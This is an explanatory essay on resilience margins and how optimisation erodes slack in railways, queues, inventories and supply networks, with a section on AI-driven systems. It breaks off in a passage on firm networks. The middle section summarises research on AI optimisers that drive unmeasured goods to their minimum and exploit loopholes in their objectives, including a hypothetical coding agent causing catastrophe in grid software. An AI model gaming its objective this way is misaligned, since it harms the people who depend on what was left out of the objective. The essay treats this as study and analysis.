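# Over-optimisation and thin resilience margins in connected AI-driven systems: how slack is lost and how to detect it

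## What is a resilience margin?

A resilience margin is the distance between a system's current operating point and the point at which it can no longer absorb a shock and recover. Railways, hospitals, factories, banks, power grids and computing services all have one. The margin tends to shrink when managers or software tune a system hard for cost, speed or output. A thin margin is more dangerous where systems depend on one another, because trouble in one can spread to the rest.

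Suppose a train can cover a line in 50 minutes, with five stops after the first station, and the planner schedules 55, which leaves one spare minute at each stop. If the train sets out three minutes late, it makes up a minute at each of the next three stops and then runs on time. On a 50-minute schedule it would stay three minutes late to the end of the line. The spare minutes are *slack*, also called a *buffer*, meaning time, stock, capacity, money or staff that is idle in normal running and that operators use when something goes wrong. The train's resilience margin is five minutes, the longest starting delay it can make up by the terminus.

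*Coupling* is dependence that lets trouble in one system reach another. The driver of the late train may be due to take the next service out, which then leaves late too. Ge, Voß and Xie (2022), in *Robustness and disturbances in public transport*, call the original delay primary and the delay it causes elsewhere secondary, or knock-on. Operating data can show the effects of coupling. In Swedish rail data, Palmqvist et al. (2017) found that each interaction between trains lowered punctuality by 1.2 percentage points at stations and by 3.9 points on the line between them.

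*Over-optimisation* means improving a measured goal past the point where the harm from lost margin exceeds the gain. For a timetable, the obvious goal is a short journey. A train with no spare minutes never arrives later by the clock than a padded train that meets the same trouble, because it leaves each stop as soon as it can. Cutting the slack therefore only benefits a passenger with no connection to catch. The harm falls on whatever depends on the published time, such as connections and the next crew. Suppose that cutting one spare minute saves 400 passengers a minute each, but on one run in ten makes 100 of them miss a connection and wait half an hour. The missed connections add an average of 300 passenger-minutes of waiting per run, less than the 400 saved, so the cut is worthwhile. If they happen on one run in five, they add 600, and the planner has over-optimised.

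Swiss Federal Railways (SBB) made the opposite trade in December 2024, when it put spare time back into the timetable for French-speaking Switzerland. The old timetable dated from the 2000s. Planners had added trains year after year, and growing crowds took longer to board. SBB's *2025 timetable*, a public notice, described the railway system under the old timetable as "on the verge of suffocation". According to CTSO's *Horaire CFF 2025* (2024), a press release from the transport conference of the western cantons, the old timetable no longer had enough spare time for good punctuality. The new one made long-distance journeys a few minutes longer.

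SBB counts a train as on time if it arrives less than three minutes late. Swissinfo's *Swiss Federal Railways reports record punctuality in 2025* gives the regional share of trains on time as 89.2% in 2023, 91.9% in 2024 and 93.4% in 2025. SBB credits the more robust timetable, which probably explains part of the improvement. But the larger rise, 2.7 points, came in 2024, when the old timetable was in force until the last 17 days of the year. SBB's annual report, *Geschaeftsbericht 2025*, also mentions full line closures that let it group building work together, and says that luck, such as the weather, still plays a considerable part.

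### The forms of slack

Slack comes in different units, which is one reason why organisations find it hard to add up.

| Form | Unit | On a railway | Elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | minutes or days | spare minutes at a stop | days between two steps of a building project |
| Stock | days of supply | spare parts in a depot | medicines in a hospital pharmacy |
| Spare capacity | idle share of capacity, in % | a reserve train | servers that wait for a surge |
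| Capital | money, or % of assets | cash to hire replacement buses | a bank's equity |
| Alternative suppliers | number able to deliver, or days needed to switch | a second maker of wheels | a second chip factory |
| Skilled people | trained people on call, or hours until they arrive | a reserve driver | an engineer who can run the plant by hand |

Different kinds of buffer can be measured in units of time. *Critical fragility in socio-technical systems* (Moran, Pijpers and colleagues, 2023) treats larger inventories, a wider supplier base and substitute inputs all as buffers that planners can express as time in a schedule. A factory that uses 100 chips a day and holds 500 has five days before a missed delivery stops the line. The time figure leaves out which shortages the buffer covers, and five days of chips don't help when the factory is short of electricians. Alternative suppliers can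 also do more than delay a stoppage. In a simulated economy of firms, *Resilient-to-Fragile Transition and Excess Volatility in Supply Chain Networks* (Martin, Moran and colleagues, 2026) found that the ability to shift orders quickly between suppliers could remove the network's fragile state altogether.

Railway planners add spare time to train schedules. National Academies' *Operating Margin and Recovery Factor Practices for Travel Time Estimation* (2026), a survey of scheduling practice, cites International Union of Railways guidance to add 1 to 1.5 minutes per 100 km, plus 3% to 7% of the running time, depending on the type of train. For a 100 km line that takes an hour, this comes to roughly three to six minutes. Planners also leave a gap between trains, called an operating margin. Both kinds of spare time use track capacity, so adding slack reduces the number of trains a railway can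 run.

More slack is not always better. Schittenhelm found in *Planning With Timetable Supplements in Railway Timetables* that the running-time supplements in the Danish timetable were about 50% larger than the international guidance, and suggested unreliable input data as one possible reason. A planner who fixed the data and then reduced the supplements would not necessarily be over-optimising.

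The effect of slack depends on where it is as well as how much there is. The statistical methods in *Causal Analysis of Railway Running Delays* compare the spare time on each section of a route with how delays change there, and can identify sections where spare time is wasted and others where trains never catch up. A little slack in the right place can greatly reduce delays. *Systemic risk approach to mitigate delay cascading in railway networks* (2023) reports that, in a model of the line from Vienna to Salzburg, adding three train services to 380 would reduce the impact of delays by 60%.

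### Large or small compared with what?

Ten spare minutes in a timetable is ample for a two-minute delay but far too little for an hour-long one. If delays follow an exponential distribution (many short ones, few long ones) with a mean of two minutes, fewer than 1 in 100 will exceed ten minutes. If the mean is five minutes, about 1 in 7 will. We therefore can't judge much from a margin in minutes without a record, or at least a guess, of the shocks to come.

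*Resilience as Graceful Extensibility to Overcome Brittleness* (Woods, 2016) builds this comparison into its definitions. Woods, a systems engineer who studies how organisations cope with surprise, calls a unit saturated when responding to current demands has used up its capacity to adapt. He defines the *risk* of saturation by comparing the remaining capacity with what ongoing and upcoming events will require. Ongoing events count because they draw on the same reserve. A train that has already lost eight of its ten spare minutes has two left, even if the timetable still shows ten. Woods adds that the limit of this capacity moves and that people tend to be overconfident about where it lies. If he is right, any figure for a margin is an estimate, and is more likely to be too high than too low.

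A resilience margin also depends on what counts as failure. Margalef, Mayoral and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Fragility*, define *critical stress* as the smallest stress that makes an object fail, and insist that nobody can measure it without first defining failure exactly. The resilience margin is then the critical stress minus the stress already present. Sweden counts a train as punctual if it is up to five minutes late, while Switzerland requires it to be less than three minutes late. A train with five spare minutes and a seven-minute delay arrives two minutes late, which is on time in both countries. With a nine-minute delay it arrives four minutes late, which is on time only in Sweden. The same slack therefore gives a wider margin under the looser definition.

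### Efficiency, robustness and resilience

People often use these terms loosely, including in the transport literature. Here, *efficiency* is how much a system delivers for the resources it uses in normal running. *Robustness* is its ability to withstand a shock without much loss. *Resilience*, in the strict sense, is its ability to recover. Ge and colleagues make a similar distinction, in which a robust system copes without having to adapt, whereas resilience also involves recovery time.

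Making a system more efficient can make it less robust. *Phase Synchronization in Railway Timetables* (2010) describes this conflict at an interchange, where a shorter wait between trains makes the journey faster but leaves less time to absorb a delay to the incoming train.

Robustness and resilience come apart over time. *Resilient Cooperative Control of Connected and Automated Mixed Traffic*, a review of traffic control, contrasts a controller that keeps performance fairly high during a disruption but recovers slowly with one that lets performance drop further and restores it fast. Put numbers on that. A service that falls to 80% of normal for ten hours loses the equivalent of two hours' output. One that falls to 40% for a single hour loses 36 minutes' worth. The second service is less robust, and most of its users would still prefer it. (Patients on a ventilator would not, so the depth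 of the fall can matter more than the total.)

Ganin, Kitsak and colleagues (2017), in *Resilience and efficiency in transportation networks*, measured the efficiency of roads in 40 US urban areas and their response to shocks. They modelled commuters' routes using public map and census data, and measured efficiency as the average yearly delay per commuter. Then they slowed a random 5% of the road links to 1 km per hour, let the modelled drivers reroute, and recalculated the delays. Delay rose by 9.5% in Los Angeles and by 56.0% in San Francisco, although normal delays in the two cities are comparable. Virginia Beach, Providence and Jacksonville had little delay on ordinary days but large delays under mild stress. They concluded that a city's normal efficiency does not predict how it will respond to disruption.

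Los Angeles and San Francisco are the best evidence for this because they start with similar delays. A percentage increase looks larger where the starting delay is small, which may make congested cities look more resilient than they are and Virginia Beach less. The model is also rough. Its delays correlated with observed ones at 0.63 in the 20 cities held back for validation, and it estimated 108 hours of delay a year for New York, against an observed 72. The team did not model repair crews, so what they call resilience is closer to robustness, though it partly reflects drivers' ability to find another route.

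### A queue near its limit

Queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, gives a clear way to calculate how a margin vanishes. In a simple example, a single server, such as a computer, answers requests one at a time and needs 10 milliseconds (ms) on average for each. Requests arrive at random, independently of one another, and the time each one needs also varies at random around the mean (following an exponential distribution in the standard model). *Utilisation*, written ρ, is the share of the server's capacity in use.

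A new request must wait for everything ahead of it and then for its own service. If S is the mean service time, N the mean number of requests already in the system and R the mean response time, then R = S + N × S. The mean number in the system equals the arrival rate times R, and the arrival rate times S is ρ, so N × S = ρR. Hence R = S + ρR, which gives

R = S / (1 − ρ).

The denominator is the idle share of the server, in other words its slack. Halving the slack doubles the response time.

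| Utilisation | Mean response time | After 5% more load | Extra load that would fill the server |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 20 ms | 21 ms | 100% |
| 90% | 100 ms | 182 ms | 11% |
| 95% | 200 ms | 4,000 ms | 5.3% |

An operator who moves work from machines at 50% utilisation to machines at 95% needs 47% fewer of them. The apparent drawback is an extra 180 ms per request, which many users would hardly notice, and a chart of average response times would look acceptable week after week. If load then grows by 5%, a server at 50% utilisation takes about 1 ms longer to respond on average. A server at 95% rises to 99.75% utilisation, and its average response time reaches four seconds. The earlier averages gave little warning of this because they measure current performance, while the margin depends on how much more load the server can take.

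The 4,000 ms is a long-run average that a server reaches only gradually. In this model, the time the queue takes to settle after a change also grows as slack disappears, from about 0.1 seconds at 50% load to 16 seconds at 95% and nearly two hours at 99.75%. A surge of a few seconds therefore does far less harm than the table suggests, but a long queue at 99.75% takes hours to drain if the load stays there. Both robustness and recovery get worse as slack runs out.

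Response times in real services differ from the model's. Steadier arrivals and more uniform jobs shorten the wait, and so does pooling. Ten such servers sharing one queue have a mean response time of about 27 ms at 95% utilisation, against 200 ms for one server alone. With 5% more load, the pool's mean rises to about 406 ms. That is much shorter than the single server's four seconds, but it is still a fifteenfold increase, from a starting figure that looked even safer.

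### What "AI-driven" covers

From here on, an AI-driven system is one whose operating decisions are made or shaped by software that learns from data or searches through possible plans. *Forecasting* software predicts demand, which influences how much stock or staff seems necessary. *Scheduling* software assigns trains, crews or jobs to times, which fixes where the spare minutes go. *Dispatch* software decides what to send where in the moment. *Pricing* software moves demand towards idle capacity, which raises utilisation. *Capacity control* software turns servers or machines on and off, which directly sets ρ in the queue above. *Software agents* are programs, now often built on large language models, that carry out multi-step tasks and call on other services to do so.

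Such software can use up a system's slack, but it can also improve the system's ability to recover. *A Temporal Planning Framework for Disruption Aware Dynamic Route Optimization* (2026) applied automated planning, a branch of AI that searches for workable sequences of actions, to trains that had to change route and schedule after a disruption. In the three smallest test cases, the last train finished 12 to 13 minutes (37% to 39%) later than in normal running. In all but the smallest case, the recovery plans needed only 6% to 13% more actions than the normal plan.

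As the test networks grew, each extra minute on the finishing time came with more total delay across all trains, from 2.3 train-minutes in the smallest network to 16.7 in the largest. The paper describes this as a strength, because trains absorbed the disruption in parallel instead of queuing behind one bottleneck. But a controller who watched only the finishing time would see a small part of the delay.

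According to *Resilient Cooperative Control of Connected and Automated Mixed Traffic*, the resilience of traffic with connected and automated vehicles depends on message delay, lost data packets, the quality of the vehicles' perception and the integrity of their information, as well as on the road layout and traffic flow that already mattered. A road network with plenty of spare lanes can therefore have a thin margin in its radio links.

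## Why does optimisation use up slack?

Optimisation doesn't have to remove slack. If a planner counts the cost of running short, the cheapest plan usually includes a buffer. The *newsvendor model*, the textbook treatment of how much stock to order, gives the size of that buffer. In the model, a shop orders once per period, before it knows the demand. Each unsold unit incurs a holding cost, and each unit short loses the shop profit or annoys a customer.

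Say the shop plans to order Q units and is wondering about one more. The extra unit is useless if demand turns out to be Q or less, and prevents a shortage if demand is higher. Adding units pays until the two expected costs are equal:

P(demand ≤ Q) × holding cost = P(demand > Q) × shortage cost,

which gives

P(demand ≤ Q) = shortage cost / (shortage cost + holding cost).

The left side is the *service level*, the share of periods in which the stock covers all the demand. *Notes on the Newsvendor Model*, a university handout, calls the right side the critical ratio. With a shortage cost of 9 and a holding cost of 1, the best service level is 90%. If demand follows a bell curve, that takes a buffer of 1.28 standard deviations on top of average demand. For an average of 100 units and a standard deviation of 20, the shop should order 126, and about 27 will remain unsold in an average period.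 A smaller order would cost the shop more on average, even though the unsold units can look like waste.

So a planner that has the right costs and calculates correctly keeps slack. Planners can end up with too little slack when costs are wrong or missing, when nobody can see the limits clearly, or when shocks don't resemble earlier ones.

### Costs that fall on other people

Suppose the stock is pump seals, and a missing seal stops a customer's production line. The seal maker still loses 9 per missing seal, but its customers lose another 90, so the full cost is 99. The critical ratio is now 99/100, so the best service level for everyone together is 99%, which requires a buffer of 2.33 standard deviations.

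| Buffer | Service level | Average unsold | Average short | Seal maker's cost | Cost to everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 26 units (1.28 s.d.) | 90% | 26.6 | 0.95 | 35 | 120 |
| 47 units (2.33 s.d.) | 99% | 46.6 | 0.07 | 47 | 53 |
| 60 units (3 s.d.) | 99.9% | 60.0 | 0.01 | 60 | 61 |

Raising the buffer from 26 units to 47 would cost the seal maker about 12 more per period and save its customers about 79. Its managers have no reason to do it unless someone pays them to. A contract that charged the seal maker 90 for each missing seal would solve the problem. Such contracts are feasible between two parties who know each other, but much harder to write when the harm falls on the customers' customers. Every firm in a long chain can then correctly calculate the stock level that is best for itself, while the chain as a whole holds too little.

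Elliott, Golub and Leduc (2020), in *Supply Network Formation and Fragility*, built this kind of neglect into a model of a whole economy. Each firm needs several customised inputs and has a few possible suppliers for each. Any supply relationship works with some probability, which firms can spend money to raise. If that probability falls below a threshold, which the economists call a precipice, production abruptly collapses. They found that for a range of productivity levels, the firms' own choices put the network exactly on the precipice, where a tiny general fall in reliability would make production collapse. A planner who maximised total welfare would never choose that position. Each firm weighs the cost of a stronger relationship against its own profit and ignores the output of firms further down the chain.

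But self-interest can also lead firms to invest too much in protection. *Specialization, Complexity & Resilience in Supply Chains* (2025) models firms that have to search for partners. Firms ignore how their robustness affects other firms' searches, which pushes them to invest too much in robustness. Other forces in the model push the other way, so firms can end up investing too much or too little.

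Vorobeychik, Mayo and colleagues (2011), in *Noncooperatively Optimized Tolerance*, simulated a forest on a grid of 128 by 128 cells, divided among between 1 and 16,384 owners. Each owner planted trees to maximise their own harvest, and lightning burned every tree connected to the one it hit. With one cell per owner, nobody had a reason to leave a gap, and when planting was free, connected trees filled the whole grid. When the number of owners was intermediate, they built more firebreaks than a single owner of the whole forest would have, because each wanted protection from badly protected neighbours. These firebreaks also matched the usual pattern of lightning less closely, which made the forest less fragile when the pattern changed. Total welfare fell only a little until there were hundreds of owners.

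The direction of the error therefore depends on who suffers from a cut. An owner who could be harmed by a neighbour's fire has a private reason to keep a firebreak, but the seal maker has no such reason to keep stock that protects mostly other people.

### What the objective leaves out

Setting a shortage cost at 9 when the correct figure is 99 underprices slack, but slack disappears more thoroughly when it has no price at all. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) analyses what happens when a machine optimises an incomplete list of goals. In its model, a person cares about L attributes of the world, and a resource limit means that more of one eventually leaves less for the others. The machine's objective includes only J of these attributes, where J is smaller than L.

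They proved that if the optimisation settles down, every attribute missing from the objective ends at its lowest possible level. If an omitted attribute were still above its minimum, the machine could give up a little of it, use the freed resources to raise one that is in the objective, and get a higher score, so the optimisation would not yet have settled.

Their example is a recommendation system with four attributes: advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Total value is the sum of the four, and their squares may add up to at most 100. The designers reward the system only for the first two, which are easier to measure. Suppose the attributes start at 1, 1, 7 and 7 (figures chosen for illustration), giving a total of 16 and a measured score of 2. As the system moves resources to the measured attributes, all four reach 5, and the total reaches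 its maximum of 20. The measured score is then 10 and can still rise. When it reaches its maximum of 14.1, the two measured attributes are at 7.1 each and the other two are at zero. The total is then also 14.1, lower than the 16 at the start.

The measured score improved steadily throughout. A railway can lose the spare minutes in its timetable in the same way if it rates its planners on journey times and trains per hour. The first cuts may well be improvements, as the first stage in the example was.

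Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell point out that driving something to its minimum need not be harmful. Their guarantee of harm requires two further conditions. Roughly, the trade-offs must get worse the further the machine goes, so that any large enough change to the world is either impossible or undesirable. The minimum of some omitted attribute must also be low enough to matter. A stock of spare parts can't fall below zero, so the second condition depends on how bad it is to have none. A shop can manage without spare umbrellas, but a lack of spare ventilators could endanger a hospital's patients.

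The model also assumes that optimisation continues to the end, but real managers usually stop earlier. Whether stopping early helps depends on the gap between the measure and the goal. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) examines this for Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to stop being a good one once people make it a target. If extreme values of the true goal are more common than extreme errors in the measure, a very high score usually reflects something good, and optimising further still helps. If extreme errors are more common, optimising further becomes useless and then harmful. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) formally defines these cases. For slack, the practical version might be to ask where an unusually large saving came from. Large savings are safe to pursue if they mostly come from better methods. If they mostly come from dropping something that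 nobody counted, the plan that appears to save the most is the most worrying.

How hard the optimiser searches also matters. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) proved that, under stated conditions, a sufficiently capable agent with a fixed objective based on outcomes causes a catastrophe, while an agent that acts simply or at random is safe. One of their examples is a coding agent that maintains an electricity grid's software. If it does nothing, the grid runs as before, and if it acts at random, it is unlikely to get a change accepted. Limiting the agent's capability by the right amount avoids the catastrophe and still produces valuable results. They also note that most known cases of AI systems exploiting loopholes in their objectives have been harmless. Their theorem is about the limit of very strong optimisation, which is far beyond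 what a manager with a spreadsheet does.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell offer two remedies. The first is for the machine to hold everything outside the objective fixed, so that any gain in the score is a real gain. This is difficult when nobody has a full list of what to hold fixed, though a rule that nobody may touch the spare minutes is easy to write. The second is for people to revise the objective frequently, each time listing the attributes that matter most at the time. This works only if the machine doesn't waste resources or change the world much between revisions, so a yearly review of targets is little use if the software can strip out a buffer in a week.

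### The best point is often near an edge

If every extra train brings in money, a planner will add trains until some limit prevents it. At that point the plan has no slack against the limit. Often this does no harm. For example, a cinema that sells every seat just turns the next customer away. Having no slack is dangerous when a small step past the limit causes a large loss.

*Non-Equilibrium Economics* (Bouchaud, 2026) illustrates this with the price of a restaurant meal. People like a popular restaurant, so a guest goes if h > p − Jφ, where h is what the guest would pay to eat in an empty room, p is the price, φ is the share of seats filled, and J is the extra value of a full room. Suppose h is 10 euros for everyone and J is 30. With a full room, the owner can charge up to 40 euros without losing anyone. At 41, the meal costs more than it is worth to the guests, and everybody stops coming.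 Going back to 40 doesn't help, because a meal in the now empty room is worth only 10. The owner has to drop the price below 10 to fill the room again.

The most profitable price is therefore at the brink of a collapse that is hard to reverse. In Bouchaud's version, where h is close to zero, the brink is at p = J. He adds that there is no early warning, since the room stays full until the collapse.

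Real guests differ, which softens the result a little. If h follows a bell curve with a mean of 10 euros and a standard deviation of 5, the same equation puts the collapse at about 30.60 euros and the price with the highest revenue at about 29.97. The room is 96% full at the highest-revenue price and 91% full just before it empties, so an attentive owner would get a slight warning. But the highest-revenue price is still only 2% below the collapse price. Charging 28 euros would cost the owner about 4% of revenue and widen the gap to 9%.

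Backing off often loses little, because results fall only slightly at first near a smooth peak. The same may be true of large planning problems. Moran and colleagues argue that scheduling and sourcing problems tend to have many solutions that are nearly as good as the best one but very different from it, and that a small change in conditions can make the best one poor or impossible. If so, a planner who chooses the safest of the nearly best plans gives up little. But it is hard to know where failure begins, since an owner who has never seen the room empty, for example, has no data on the price that empties it.

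Bouchaud acknowledges that models like this toy restaurant show what can happen. He writes that there is so far "no smoking gun", meaning no precise prediction that data have clearly confirmed. In an earlier review, *The Self-Organized Criticality Paradigm in Economics & Finance* (2024), he also allows that the analogies with physics may all be misleading. The example does show that a well-informed owner with a sensible objective, profit, can end up with almost no margin.

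### Slack where the trouble used to be

Slack that survives optimisation can be in the wrong place. Carlson and Doyle, in *Highly Optimized Tolerance*, introduced the idea with a forest on a grid of 32 by 32 sites. A spark burns every tree connected to the site where it lands. The yield is the average share of the grid that still has trees after a spark. The designer knows that sparks land mostly towards one corner, and plants trees one at a time, each where it raises the expected yield most.

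The resulting forest is dense, with a yield above 90%. Its compact patches are separated by lines of empty sites that work as firebreaks. These empty sites are the forest's slack, and most of them are where sparks are common. Elsewhere the patches are large, because firebreaks there would take up land and rarely stop a fire.

Newman, Girvan and Farmer (2002), in *Optimal design, robustness, and risk aversion*, solved a version of the model exactly. In two dimensions, the best patch size is proportional to the spark probability raised to the power −2/3, so where sparks are 1,000 times rarer, the best patches are 100 times larger. This works well as long as sparks keep to the old pattern. If they start to land where they used to be rare, each one burns 100 times as much. If they become equally likely everywhere, large patches are hit more often because they are large, and big fires become more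 likely than small ones.

The designed forest is also sensitive to mistakes. One tree planted in a firebreak lets the fire through to the next patch. A forest planted at random yields much less, but it doesn't matter where the sparks land, and one more tree makes hardly any difference. Carlson and Doyle call the designed state *highly optimised tolerance*, meaning that it performs well under the shocks the designer expected and is extremely sensitive to all others.

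They say their model is "emphatically not meant to realistically represent any specific system", and it fits real forest fires poorly. In Newman and colleagues' solution, fires above a given size become about 32 times rarer when that size increases tenfold, compared with about 3 times rarer in data on real fires. The more modest insight that carries over is that an optimiser that learns from past events puts slack where those events happened, so the total amount of slack is a poor guide to protection from new ones.

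Newman and colleagues also give the best-known reply, which is to make the designer averse to large losses, so that losing half the forest counts as more than twice as bad as losing a quarter. When they optimised again on a grid of 128 by 128 sites, the average yield fell from 0.904 to 0.900 with moderate risk aversion and to 0.888 with stronger aversion. The largest fires became far rarer, and fires that burn the whole forest disappeared.

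This is still optimisation, but with an objective the designer has changed. A related method, *robust optimisation*, considers a range of possible conditions and looks for the plan with the best worst-case result. Bouchaud similarly proposes that regulators and operators include an explicit measure of robustness in whatever they optimise, and accept some loss of efficiency in normal times.

The reply also has limits. Newman and colleagues expected their safer forest to cope better with misplaced trees and new spark patterns, since its largest patches are smaller, but they didn't test this. They also warn that safety could mean a much larger loss of performance in other models. And a plan that is robust against a list of conditions may still fail under conditions that aren't on the list. Carlson and Doyle's suggestion to back off from the peak avoids the need for a list, but someone still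 has to decide how far to back off.

### Calm periods

A planner's calculations can be wrong from the start, or become wrong when the world changes. They can also become wrong gradually, because people learn from the recent past, when they may have been lucky.

Suppose a plant's yearly chance of a serious failure is either 1% or 5%, and its manager thinks the two equally likely. Ten years then pass without a failure, which had a 90% chance of happening if the yearly risk is 1% and a 60% chance if it is 5%. The manager should now think there is about a 60% chance that the lower figure is right. This is weak evidence that the plant is safe, but the manager can easily mistake it for proof and cut a buffer that costs money every year.

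The economist Hyman Minsky described a cycle of this kind in finance. His paper *The Financial Instability Hypothesis* (1992) sorts borrowers into three groups. *Hedge* borrowers can pay both the interest and the repayments on their debts out of income. *Speculative* borrowers can pay the interest but have to renew the loans when they fall due. *Ponzi* borrowers can't pay the interest, and must borrow more or sell assets. A firm that earns 100 a year and owes 1,500 at 4% is a speculative borrower, because it can pay the 60 in interest but can't repay much of the debt. If the rate rises to 7%, the interest is 105, and the firm becomes a Ponzi borrower with no change in its business.

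Minsky held that over long periods of prosperity an economy moves from mostly hedge finance towards more speculative and Ponzi finance. Lenders profit from selling debt and keep inventing new kinds of it. When the authorities then raise interest rates to fight inflation, borrowers who are short of cash have to sell assets, often at the same time, and asset prices may collapse. Even a moderate shock can cause this, because the good years have already used up the margin.

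Moran and colleagues apply the same idea to regulation and to railways. Regulators bring in rules after a crash. Perceived risk then falls, the rules start to look like a needless cost, and officials remove them. A railway manager who sees trains running well may cut the reserve crew. Bouchaud notes that when stocks are a little above the critical point, crises are so rare that a further cut looks safe.

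*Risk management in a dynamic society* (Rasmussen, 1997) is the classic account in industrial safety. Rasmussen studied accidents at hazardous plants over several decades. Managers press for lower costs, workers look for ways to do the job with less effort, and everyday conditions vary enough that both groups keep trying small changes. Cheaper and easier methods tend to stick, so over time the work moves towards the limit of what is safe. Backup protection hides this movement, because when one safeguard lapses the others still hold and nothing visible happens.

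Rasmussen's main example is the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise*, which capsized off Zeebrugge in 1987 after sailing with its bow doors open. Different people had added equipment to the ship, allowed overweight trucks and too many passengers, moved the ship to a harbour where docking worked differently, and pressed for quicker departures. Each was trying to save money or time in their own department, and none could see how much slack the others had already used up. Rasmussen thought that if the final slip hadn't happened, another would have set off the same accident later.

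This account is persuasive as a story, but accident reports are a biased sample. Investigators look for drift after a disaster and don't study the ferry companies that cut the same corners without having one, or those that resisted the pressure. *Modeling Rasmussen's Dynamic Modeling Problem* reproduces the drift in a simulation, which shows that the account is coherent but not how common drift is.

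Rasmussen doubted that adding margin works for long, because people adapt to it. He thought it more promising to make the boundary visible to the people doing the work and let them practise near it. He argued that working close to a known boundary may be safer than working with a large margin that pressure will wear away unpredictably. This leaves open how to see the boundary, which is easy for a shelf of seals but very hard for a shipping company.

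### When a cut goes too far

Some slack is waste. In the table above, a buffer of 60 seals costs more than one of 47 even with all the customers' losses included, and cutting it to 47 would make everyone better off.

In the same table, a deeper cut from 47 seals to 26 saves about 20 in holding costs per period and adds about 0.88 missing seals. The cut is worthwhile if each missing seal costs less than about 23, counting everybody's losses, so it makes sense at a shortage cost of 9 but is over-optimisation at 99. This test only requires knowing whether the shortage cost is clearly above or below 23, and in many cases a few telephone calls to customers would be enough to find out.

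Whether a smaller buffer reduces the resilience margin also depends on why the firm cut it. If the standard deviation of demand falls from 20 to 10, perhaps because the firm has better forecasts or steadier customers, a buffer of 23 seals gives the same 99% protection that 47 gave before, so the firm can halve its buffer and keep its margin. If demand is as variable as ever and the firm cuts to 23 because nothing has gone wrong lately, it saves the same amount but can expect a shortage in about one period in eight, and its accounts won't show the difference until the first busy period.

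Where losses grow gradually, as they do with seals, a firm can find the right stock level by trial. It cuts a little, watches for shortages and puts some stock back if there are too many of them. The restaurant owner can't do this, because the first clear sign that the price is too high may be an empty room. Where losses might jump suddenly, a planner needs some evidence of where the jump would happen before cutting, or else needs to stay a deliberate distance from the plan that looks best.

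## How does connection between systems change the margin they need?

To find where losses might jump, a planner has to look at a system's neighbours as well as its own buffer. A workshop that needs one delivery before it can start a job allows some spare time in case the delivery is late. If it needs ten deliveries, it can't start until the last one arrives. Suppose the delays are independent and follow an exponential distribution with a mean of one hour. The latest of two deliveries is then 1.5 hours late on average, the latest of five 2.3 hours, and the latest of ten 2.9 hours. The workshop therefore needs more spare time for ten deliveries than for one.

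### When every task waits for several others

This effect can build up as delays pass from task to task, as Moran, Romeijnders and colleagues (2023) showed in *Timeliness criticality in complex systems*. In their model, each task waits for K tasks from the step before. Its delay is the longest delay among those K, minus a buffer B, but never below zero, plus a new random delay ε of its own:

delay = max(0, longest of the K earlier delays − B) + ε.

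The tasks could be trains that wait for crews from earlier trains, or firms that wait for parts. New delays follow an exponential distribution, and their mean is the unit of time, so if new delays average two minutes, a buffer of 4 is eight minutes.

To see when delays die out, suppose that the chance of a delay longer than x shrinks like e^(−αx) when x is large, with α between 0 and 1. Waiting for K tasks makes a very long delay about K times as likely. Subtracting the buffer cuts the chance by a factor of e^(−αB). Adding a new random delay raises it again, by a factor of 1/(1 − α). So in one step the chance of a very long delay changes by a factor of

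K e^(−αB) / (1 − α).

Delays stay bounded if this factor is 1 or less for some α. It is smallest at α = 1 − 1/B, where it equals K B e^(1−B). Setting that equal to 1 gives the *critical buffer*, the larger solution of

B exp(1 − B) = 1/K.

A schedule absorbs its delays when its buffer is above the critical value. If the buffer is below that value, the average delay grows without limit, increasing at each step by the difference between the critical buffer and the actual one.

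| Tasks each one waits for (K) | Critical buffer | Result with a buffer of 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 3.50 to spare |
| 2 | 2.68 | 1.82 to spare |
| 5 | 3.99 | 0.51 to spare |
| 7 | 4.44 | 0.06 to spare |
| 10 | 4.89 | delay grows by 0.39 per step |
| 20 | 5.74 | delay grows by 1.24 per step |

A buffer of 4.5 times the average new delay is safe when each task waits for five others. If the planner then adds links until each task waits for ten, the same buffer is too small, and the average accumulated delay grows at each step by 0.39 times the average new delay. If new delays average two minutes, that adds up to an hour after about 77 steps.

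Prevention requires only a modest amount of extra buffer if someone plans for it. The critical buffer grows only about as fast as the logarithm of K, the number of dependencies, so going from five dependencies to ten requires 22% more buffer.

The formula holds for very large networks. In simulations with 10,000 tasks, the critical buffer was about 3.68 at K = 5 and 4.04 at K = 7, roughly 0.3 to 0.4 below the theoretical values. Moran and colleagues attribute the gap to the network's limited size. If the gap is similar at K = 10, a buffer of 4.5 might barely hold in a network of 10,000 tasks and fail in a much larger one. Adding tasks can therefore reduce the margin too.

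A buffer slightly above the critical value can still allow long periods of delay. In one simulation at K = 7, with a buffer less than 0.2% above the critical value, the average delay rose above the buffer and stayed there for 24,582 steps before falling back. On a railway where delays pass from train to train ten times a day, that would take almost seven years. The fits for K = 5 imply that halving the distance to the critical buffer makes such episodes nearly twice as long on average, and about three times as large in total delay.

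The team also ran the model on two records of real contacts, between pupils at a high school and between employees at a workplace, treating each meeting as a task that can't start until everyone has arrived. Both networks had a critical buffer. It was lower than in artificial networks with similar numbers of people, probably because real contacts are sparser, and delays began to grow more gradually below it. The team simulated the delays, so this is a fair test of whether the effect survives in an irregular network, but it doesn't show how delays behave in practice.

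The main model is also much simpler than a real railway. Every task has the same buffer and waits for the same number of others, chosen at random at each step. The model leaves out adaptations such as rerouting a train or finding another supplier. The buffer returns to full size at every step, whereas a real stock of parts shrinks with each late delivery. Replacing the exponential delays with a half bell curve made little difference, but Moran and colleagues expect that delays with a much heavier tail, where extreme cases are more common, would change the nature of the transition. The numbers in the table are therefore not suitable for planning a real timetable. The direction of the effect, though, depends only on tasks having to wait for the slowest of several others, which is common.

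### Stocks in a network of firms

Stocks also give firms time, and Martin and colleagues found a similar threshold in their simulated economy. Each firm makes one product from K inputs and can't replace one input with another, so its scarcest input limits its output. Each firm's productivity varies randomly and independently of the others, with typical swings of size σ, so σ = 0.2 means swings of roughly 20%. Firms order more than the next period's production requires, and part of the stock spoils. A supplier that can't fill all its orders divides what it has among its customers in proportion to their orders.

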